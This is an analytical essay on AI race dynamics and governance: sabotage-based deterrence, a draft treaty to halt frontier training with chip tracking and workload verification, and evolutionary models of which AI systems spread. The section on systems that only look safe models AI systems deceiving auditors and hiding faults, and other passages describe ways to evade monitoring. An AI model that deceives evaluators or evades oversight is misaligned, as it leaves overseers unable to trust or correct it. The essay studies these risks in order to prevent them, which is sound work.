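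The best evidence of racing comes from the founders of Chinese companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese report paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. Both evidently want to overtake the Americans. DeepSeek is one of the rivals that Americans now give as a reason to hurry, but according to *The Imitation Trap*, it would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in 2022. That release persuaded Liang that AGI was a good bet.

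However, Liao told VOA that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is a competition over weapons and command, and an army could enter it without believing in superintelligence.

The evidence that China is trying hard to keep up and to stop depending on American chips is much stronger than the evidence that its government is rushing to build AGI. Outsiders can't rule out a secret project, and Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if AI began to improve itself. But if China is mostly following, the usual argument for American racing is partly backwards, because faster American progress gives Chinese companies better models to learn from.

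### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a way to prevent a dash for superintelligence without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each power spies on its rivals' most advanced AI projects.
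2. If one of them seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival secretly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. If that fails, the rival can attack more openly, first with cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and in the last resort with missiles aimed at the data centre.
4. Because every power expects this, none of them makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already more or less in this position, since no state would willingly let another acquire the means to dominate it. They want governments to stabilise deterrence by stating how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favour keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

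Threatening to stop a rival's rush to build artificial general intelligence is appealing because it requires very little trust. A country that fears such a rush can make the threat without a signed agreement.

The threat may not be believable, however. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a government might hesitate to risk nuclear war over a program that might be less dangerous than its spies claimed. Secret sabotage is safer for the attacker but may achieve less, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places and resume training a few weeks later.

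If spies have a 70 percent chance of noticing a dash in time, and sabotage then has a 60 percent chance of stopping it, the dash will fail 42 percent of the time. A government that cares only about the average result would still try, unless the harm from failure was more than about 1.4 times the benefit of success. If both chances were 90 percent, the dash would fail 81 percent of the time, and harm about a quarter as large as the benefit would be enough to deter the government.

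The hardest part may be noticing in time that a rival is building a superintelligence. The training run could look much like one for an ordinary commercial model, with nothing as visible as a missile launch. A country that waits for proof before attacking may be too late, but if it attacks early it may bomb a data centre that is only training a chatbot. The security dilemma applies here as well, because guards, backup copies and underground data centres protect a company from thieves but also make sabotage harder, so a rival could mistake them for preparations for a rush to superintelligence.

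Deterrence could also fail by encouraging others to race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers what would happen if a state broke a halt because it believed it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but those with their own computing hardware might join the race if they weren't sure the sabotage would work. MIRI's researchers still want to keep the threat of sabotage as a last resort for enforcing a treaty, after sanctions and other pressure. The threat is more plausible in that role because a treaty could define in advance what counts as a breach.

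Without a treaty, deterrence would leave both countries free to develop AI up to the point the other would tolerate. They might misjudge that point, or lose control of a system that neither considered worth attacking. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since raised the worry about losing control himself. In a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

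## What a verified halt would need

A treaty could replace threats of sabotage with agreed limits, but only if each country could check that the other was keeping to them. The most detailed attempt to work out how they could check is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Cheating is more tempting the longer it can stay hidden, so many of the articles are about detecting it.

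### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the number of operations that go into training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or oversight |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing |
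| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> |

The ceiling is low. The example ceiling in Keep the Future Human was a thousand times higher, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using those models, but developers could no longer make large changes to them. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

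A developer might understate the size of a run, or split a large run into several that each look permissible. To catch this, inspectors would read the code and data before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP began, and could ask for copies of the model as it trained. These checks would miss a run at a site the inspectors didn't know about.

### Why chips are the point of control

AI progress comes from better algorithms, more data and more computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a drive, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for these chips. TSMC uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three firms produce the special memory the chips need. China is still developing its own supply chain.

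Frontier training also needs a great many chips at once. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. (He co-wrote the draft treaty, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would complete 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. That would take 16 H100s a thousand years, but a data centre with 100,000 of them could do it in two months.

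Someone could try to link many small groups of chips over the internet. Eight groups of 16 would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three months if they lost no time communicating. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but it might be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it once needed. It also describes a sceptic's objection that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control of computer networks everywhere. That seems exaggerated while frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, but it could become accurate if training keeps getting easier to spread out.

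### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would have to find the chips in its own country and convince the other that it had not hidden any. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
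| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This order makes sense because most sites would come under monitoring at about the time they could first finish a banned run. But the timetable conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

Authorities would ask owners to declare their chips and then compare the declarations with sales records. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a large data centre needs power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that none is a disguised data centre.

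Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of such an agreement. Satellites reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100s but might miss smaller ones, which look like ordinary buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on spotting rogue data centres.

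Koopmanschap and Barten also show how incomplete the public record is. Epoch AI had located the buildings holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the company that owned 15.7 million of the chips, and it attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could do much better, since they have spies and can demand sales records, and Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

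But a cheater would need only a small number of the missing chips. At the speeds above, 16,000 hidden H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in a year. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would act only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and the other country could respond with sanctions, but it would have to act without seeing inside the building. Negotiators could fix this by denying a country a vote on inspections of its own sites. Otherwise, the treaty would depend heavily on spies and whistleblowers,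 to whom it offers protection and asylum.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control than old ones. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making machines would require the council's consent, because a country could use the machines to build a factory, leave the treaty, and keep making chips for years.

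Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. Thieves might still take chips in transit. A government that saw the treaty coming could stockpile chips beforehand, which is one reason the search for existing chips matters so much.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The operator of a monitored data centre could cheat by training a new model while claiming to run an old one. Inspectors would therefore watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator declared. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

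Scher and colleagues believe today's chips have too many security weaknesses for reliable remote monitoring. A treaty that started now would therefore need to have inspectors on site or keep the chips switched off. Both are possible with existing technology, but switching the chips off would also stop them from running permitted AI uses.

Power monitoring is experimental. When chips train a model together, they usually calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect such training when someone hides it in work declared as running a model. Training in which the chips didn't keep step might be harder to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip. A large data centre whose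 operator was trying to fool the meter would be a much tougher test.

Companies and armies would be reluctant to admit inspectors who could read everything on their machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way round this:

1. Devices on every data cable into or out of the data centre compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but it doesn't reveal what the data are.
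2. An inspector later picks some of the fingerprints and demands the data behind them.
3. The operator sends those data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the fingerprints and that the work was allowed, while protecting the operator's secrets.

Another device would remove messages a cheat had hidden in the timing of the traffic. All of this is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build, but a version that could withstand a hostile government would presumably take much longer.

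Rerunning declared work is closer to practical use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a company that trains or runs a model for a client records fingerprints of the intermediate results. The client then repeats selected parts of the calculation in a protected area of a processor and compares the results. The method runs on standard equipment. Its purpose is to show customers that they got what they paid for, but an inspector could use something similar to expose a false declaration. It wouldn't reveal work that nobody had declared.

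The most ambitious proposals would build monitoring into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes hardware that would certify whether each job was training or running a model, but an operator might delete certificates or mix in chips that didn't issue them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a way to check a chip's location. The chip signs its reply to a signal with a secret key, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, so the paper calls research into tamper-proofing essential. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed case containing the AI chip and a second processor that could enforce rules. If anyone broke in, the device would erase its keys and might also destroy the chip.

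A 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others estimated that ideal on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop and that weaker ones might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, so in late 2025 they still expected development to take two to five more years. Replacing the world's chips with ones that include the mechanisms might then take about four years, though they hope that engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

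### How better algorithms weaken the limits

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would become less effective over time even if nobody broke it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and Peter Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. If the factor is *g*, then after *t* years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations does what a run of *g*<sup>*t*</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would do now.

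| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| What 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match after five years | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Time until a permitted run matches 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the estimate for Grok 4 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Time until an unmonitored run of 10<sup>22</sup> matches 10<sup>24</sup> today | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

After five years at the slower rate, a permitted run would do about half as much as Grok 4's training did. At the faster rate, it would do nearly 16 times as much as Grok 4's training. Companies rarely publish figures for their latest models, but Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used in frontier training was growing four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and five years at the faster rate would take a permitted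 run well past them too. At 60 times a year, a permitted run would match Grok 4's training in about eighteen months.

Governments could compensate by continuing to lower the limits, but after five years at the slower rate, the ceiling on training would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level that would now interest inspectors. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, which is less powerful than a good gaming computer today.

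Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during a halt might give inspectors very little warning.

These calculations may exaggerate the danger somewhat. Some of the most important improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so people who could train only small models might not get the full benefit. Improvements would also be harder to test during a halt for the same reason. But even much slower progress would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective.

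### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many sites. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. Officials would keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations could use only those.

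Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if such research became a crime, the effort put into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 percent and the yearly gain in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) fell in proportion, efficiency that would have improved 243-fold in five years would improve only about 1.7-fold (3<sup>0.5</sup>). Even an imperfect ban could therefore make the limits on chips last much longer. Scher calls the guess speculative, though, and secret government projects might employ the most capable of the remaining researchers.

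Research is much harder to inspect than chips. A researcher can work out an idea on paper, test it on a few chips, and describe it to a colleague in a sentence. Scher cites a study that found about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power to develop than 8 H100s provide. The draft would let anyone keep twice that much computing power without monitoring. It is also hard to separate forbidden research from legitimate projects that use similar methods.

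Inspectors would have some advantages. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, so governments could interview many of them and notice if a group of leading researchers disappeared from public work. Promising ideas often fail in larger tests, so a cheat would need to run such tests, and most of the chips for them would be in monitored data centres. If inspectors read the training code there, anyone who had secretly found a better method couldn't use it on a large scale without exposing it.

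Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying could begin almost immediately. AI systems might review companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need proof that the review had covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, so interviews would be of little use.

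### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues think if the United States and China were the only countries to stop, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They hope access to chips would persuade most countries to join the halt. Members could own AI chips and run permitted models under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members.

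If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence and sanctions didn't stop it, the treaty would allow "Protective Actions", which could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A country that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and couldn't use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action afterwards.

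A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that members could install switches to disable each other's chips, or could keep important data centres in third countries.

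These measures might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. They are much less convincing against the United States or China, either of which could veto the council's decisions and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Other countries might also have little time to respond, because a country that openly broke the treaty with 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in two months. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories might increase the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

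A government could also misuse the military provision by attacking a rival's data centre for ordinary strategic reasons and claiming that it was preventing superintelligence. The required explanation and review would make this more embarrassing, but an attacker that sat on the council could veto any penalty.

### Concentration of power

The same institutions that prevent a secret AI project could help a government control its people. The draft would gather chips in fewer places, track researchers and let officials decide which AI methods are legal. Two governments would start with a veto over these decisions, while other members could make recommendations that the council could ignore. Scher warns that officials could use some of the methods for checking research to suppress dissent or legitimate science.

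Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would give societies time to decide who should have that power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. They also say that narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

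Scher and colleagues don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, which weakens that reply. On their view, a company that built one would probably not gain lasting power over everyone else. The danger of a few people controlling superintelligence matters more to readers who are optimistic about controlling it, but those readers also have less reason to accept decades of monitoring.

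The objection is strongest if the halt is long, because officials would have years to extend their powers and could always say that the danger hadn't passed. Courts, a fixed expiry date and giving more countries a vote would help. The draft has no expiry date and leaves the length of a halt to world leaders. Monitoring only large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring researchers, but better algorithms would then weaken the halt more quickly.

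### Technical and political feasibility

Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence for now if governments adopted it today, but they say governments lack the political will. A working inspection device wouldn't create that will in the US or China, and even if both countries' presidents wanted a halt, they couldn't find every hidden chip.

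The technical claim has probably become harder to defend since they wrote the draft. In August 2025, they thought inspectors could concentrate on new training, because it wasn't obvious that running existing models would speed up progress towards superintelligence much. Developers now use their models for a growing share of AI research. If a model can do much of that research by itself, inspectors also have to know what it is working on, and a few hidden chips may be enough to run it. Banning the model might not help, because nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

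Political obstacles can disappear faster than technical ones. Peter Barnett thinks a government's refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, but that algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. A serious accident might persuade both governments within weeks to accept a halt, but by then they might no longer be able to enforce one. To prepare, they could start tracking chips, train inspectors and pay for research on tamper-proof hardware. Even if they never agreed to a halt, these measures would help them enforce a milder limit on the pace of development.

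## How human choices change what is selected

Governments and large buyers can influence which AI systems spread without stopping anyone from developing them. Fines make some systems less profitable and large orders make others more profitable, even while developers compete as hard as before. Their effect depends on how strongly competition favours the systems people don't want and how quickly developers can redesign those systems.

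### Separating selection from redesign

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that inheritance need not be exact, measures these two effects separately. Suppose every AI system has a number *z* for some trait, such as how much it cuts corners on safety, and a fitness *w*, which is the number of successors it leaves. Let z̄ and w̄ be the averages across all systems, and let Δ*z* be the difference between a system and its average successor. A system with *w* successors counts *w* times in the next generation, so the new average of the trait is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/w̄, where E means the average over all present systems. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

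Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), equals E(*wz*) − w̄z̄. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the average change between systems and their successors, with systems that leave more successors counting for more. In living things this change comes largely from mutation. In AI it includes redesign, meaning everything developers deliberately change between one version and the next.

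Suppose half of all systems are careful (*z* = 0, *w* = 1) and half cut corners (*z* = 1, *w* = 1.2). Average fitness is 1.1, and the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If nobody redesigns anything, selection raises average corner-cutting by 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045, so the share of systems that cut corners rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent after one generation and would reach 86 percent after ten.

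To hold the share of corner-cutters steady in that first generation, redesign has to remove 0.045 from it. Developers could do this by making one in twelve of the corner-cutters' successors careful. If they converted one in ten every generation, the share would settle at 40 percent. To eliminate corner-cutting, they would have to convert more than one in six every generation, because corner-cutters keep their advantage however rare they become.

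*Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on the evolution of consciousness, points out that selection has little influence on the outcome when the second term is much larger than the first. This might now be the case in AI development because, as Boudry and Friederich emphasize, developers can change a model in large, deliberate steps.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their successors. People decide which designs get computing power, so they set the designs' fitness, *w*, but they don't control what the systems propose. The designs form a branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier point, and fitness can fall from one generation to the next. Harris's proof that fitness approaches the highest reachable level assumes that this level is finite and that every system has at least some fixed chance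 of producing a copy that makes only exact copies of itself. The model leaves out communication between AIs and their adaptation to human behavior, so it probably makes human control of *w* look easier than it would be.

### Making corner-cutting unprofitable

Rules can reverse the selection term. Suppose cutting corners gives a system a 10 percent advantage, so its fitness is 1.10 and a careful system's is 1. A regulator catches 30 percent of corner-cutters each generation, and each one caught loses 40 percent of its successors through fines, lost customers or a forced withdrawal. The average loss is 12 percent, which lowers the corner-cutters' fitness to 1.10 × 0.88, or about 0.97. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful systems then halves about every 21 generations.

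If cutting corners gives an advantage *a*, is detected with probability *q* and brings a loss *L* when detected, it declines when (1 + *a*)(1 − *qL*) < 1. With a 40 percent loss, the regulator has to catch about 23 percent of corner-cutters if their advantage is 10 percent, but about 42 percent if it is 20 percent. A rule that works when competition is weak may therefore fail in a close race, where saving a few weeks is worth much more.

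Penalties that hit every copy of a model at once reduce its long-run growth more than the average loss suggests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that AI systems of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect all of them, and their success then depends on the lineage's growth over many generations. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each generation that regulators find a flaw and cut the whole lineage by 40 percent. Its long-run growth factor is 1.10 × 0.6<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.94, so the ratio halves in about 12 generations. If the same average loss were spread evenly, at 12 percent per generation, halving would take about 21. The difference arises because growth multiplies across generations, so occasional large losses reduce it more than steady small ones with the same average.

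### What different rules select for

Most rules on AI act on fitness, but each also rewards something that its authors didn't intend.

| Rule | Intended to favour | May also favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Systems that seldom hurt anyone | Systems whose harm is hard to trace |
| Licensing | Systems that pass a safety test | Large companies that can afford the process |
| Public procurement | Systems that meet the buyer's standards | Special versions made for that buyer |
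| Audits | Systems with few hidden faults | Systems that look safe to the auditor |
| Release rules | Systems that developers have tested before customers use them | Powerful systems that companies use only internally |

Liability works best when an accident is obvious and the company can pay for it. An AI that crashes a train becomes much less profitable, but one that gives a million people slightly worse medical advice may not. A company worth $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would charge riskier developers more before anything went wrong, but an insurer can't price a disaster that would bankrupt it too.

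Licensing is a much harsher form of selection, since a system that fails the test is shut out of the legal market. But it selects only for what the test covers, and it stops selecting once the developer has the licence, unless regulators require renewals. It can also leave fewer developers, which makes them easier to monitor but reduces the variety of designs.

A public buyer can change selection without forbidding anything. Suppose a government buys only careful systems, while systems that cut corners earn 10 percent more than careful ones in the rest of the market. If revenue determines how many successors a system leaves, a government responsible for about 4.5 percent of all spending can keep half of all systems careful. One responsible for a little over 9 percent would eventually eliminate corner-cutting. Government orders have the most effect when careful systems are rare, because fewer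 sellers share the orders. This generously assumes that the government can tell which systems are careful, and that a company can't sell it one version and everyone else another.

Release rules apply before a system has many users, when it is easiest to withdraw. Customers who had become attached to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI withdrew it, and a regulator that wanted to withdraw a popular system might face similar protests. But a rule that applies only at release doesn't affect the models a company keeps for its own research, which are the ones that help design the next generation.

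### Systems that only look safe

Suppose auditors impose the penalties in the first example, and a third kind of system appears that cuts corners and hides it. Hiding reduces the number of its successors by 3 percent, but the auditors catch only 5 percent of these systems. Its fitness is 1.10 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 1.05. Careful systems have a fitness of 1 and open corner-cutters 0.97, so the hidden kind replaces both, while audit results improve every year. To reverse this, auditors would have to catch about 16 percent of the hidden cases.

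Harris proves more generally that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours deception as well as ability. Suppose evaluators unknowingly reward the sum of usefulness and deception. A system that scores 9 for usefulness and 3 for deception then beats one that scores 10 and 1, although the second is more useful and more honest.

Harris suggests that people could reduce this risk by using purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment to decide which systems reproduce. That would help wherever such a task exists, but objective criteria select only for what they measure. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, an entirely objective charge for each token ruined the agents' accuracy. Many of the traits people care about most, such as whether a model will behave as well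 next year as it did in testing, have no agreed objective measure.

Auditors can still make hiding faults less advantageous. They can keep their tests secret, change them often, and check how systems behave with real customers, since a system would find these checks harder to distinguish from ordinary use than laboratory tests. Rewarding employees who report hidden faults would also help. These measures don't have to be perfect, because the calculation depends on the average benefit of hiding faults.

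### What it would take to control selection completely

These rules change what selection favours but leave it running. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what it would take to control it for good. He imagined people who had copied their minds into computers. To stay competitive, they buy in more and more of their abilities, from arithmetic to decisions about their own lives, until the economy may contain nothing conscious. In a milder scenario the workers remain conscious, but only those who do nothing except dull work survive. Bostrom didn't claim that either would happen. He wanted to know what people could do if competition was leading there, and his answer runs roughly as follows:

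1. People could try to prevent unwanted kinds of agents from arising. Exact copying would stop random mutations, but learning and new combinations of abilities would still produce surprises. Some people would also choose to compete at any cost.
2. They would therefore have to change which agents succeed. Taxing agents that give up valued traits, and subsidizing those that keep them, would cost less than a ban, because many of the first kind are harmless or useful.
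3. A country that did this alone would give up some economic strength. Others would outgrow it, and selection would start again among countries.
4. Only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could keep such a policy going.

He gave three reasons why a free market wouldn't achieve this. Powerful agents might steal from weaker ones, or get governments to do it for them. People's values might drift over generations. And each person who wanted a worthwhile future might leave it to others to pay for.

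*From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection among the people and AIs inside them, and the same approach shows why Bostrom worried about other countries. Suppose two countries have the same number of AI systems, and one in ten cuts corners in the first country and nine in ten in the second. Penalties in both countries leave corner-cutters with 3 percent fewer successors than careful systems, but corner-cutting makes the second country richer, so after one generation it has 10 percent more systems than the first. The share of systems that cut corners has then fallen slightly within each country, to 9.7 and 89.7 percent, but risen from 50 to 51.6 percent across the two.

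Bostrom's third step still assumes a lot. A country that grows more slowly loses influence, but it can last a very long time if it can defend itself. Countries could also agree on a common tax and keep competing in everything else. Bostrom would count a stable alliance like that as a singleton, and even a shared moral code if it included its own enforcement. This broad definition makes his conclusion less alarming but also less informative, because almost any arrangement that solved the problem would count as a singleton.

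Other arrangements that would qualify as a singleton are dangerous. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and Bostrom's earlier paper warns that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. People who live under a bad government today may be able to flee, and the government may lose a war or fall behind its neighbours. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to flee, and no rival state could defeat or overtake it. Suppose continued competition is worth 40 on some scale, a good singleton 100 and a bad one 0. Creating a singleton is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of being good. If a bad one is worth −100, the chance has to be above 70 percent. Someone who expects competition to end badly should accept a lower chance of a good singleton, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate any of these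 numbers.

### Whether human influence shrinks over time

The LessWrong user who disagreed with Morse expected people's control to shrink over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for this. The argument doesn't require any AI to plot against people, or even to disobey them.

They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need people's work. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If competition led companies to hand nearly all the work to AI, wages would stop being the main way people got money to spend. Workers and students might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

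A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who relied on machines wouldn't have to worry about that. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

In terms of the Price equation, people now set much of *w* through their spending, votes and labour. If these mattered less, people might still redesign particular systems but have little say in which ones spread. They might not notice how much influence they had lost, because they could be growing richer from shares in AI companies or payments from the state.

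Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share them out, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income at a time when it no longer relied on them for revenue.

Not every oil state fits the comparison. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Politicians also compete hard for the votes of retired people, who do little paid work. But Norway still needs its people to run and defend the country, and most pensioners have working relatives, so neither example shows what would happen if almost everyone became economically unnecessary. Norway's experience does suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

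In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. He says it describes a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how societies usually behave. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks a "social singularity" is possible, meaning a sudden break in society caused by the mere approach of powerful AI.

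Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that the companies and governments that gain from AI would use their growing power to weaken resistance. Jedlička's criticism is still fair, because the signs of opposition in 2026, such as the statement from over a thousand employees of AI companies, make a smooth and unopposed decline look unlikely. But people can resist and fail, and they might also elect a government that promises to restrain AI companies and then uses their systems to stay in power.

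### Whether good values can compete

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith granted that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI in the long run. But he distinguished labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect a child doesn't need to be a good fighter. Similarly, human values might prosper even if AI did all the work, as long as the AI worked for people who held them.

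Carlsmith then asked whether good values would lose anyway. Some competition, such as an arms race, makes everyone worse off, and rivals who see this have a reason to stop together. He was more troubled by competition in which some values are themselves an advantage. In his example, a race to settle other galaxies, most competitors avoid wasting resources because they want to build something with them. "Locusts", which care only about spreading, would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They would have no reason to accept a deal to slow down, because waste doesn't bother them. People who refuse to lie, or who stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing, might face a milder form of the same disadvantage.

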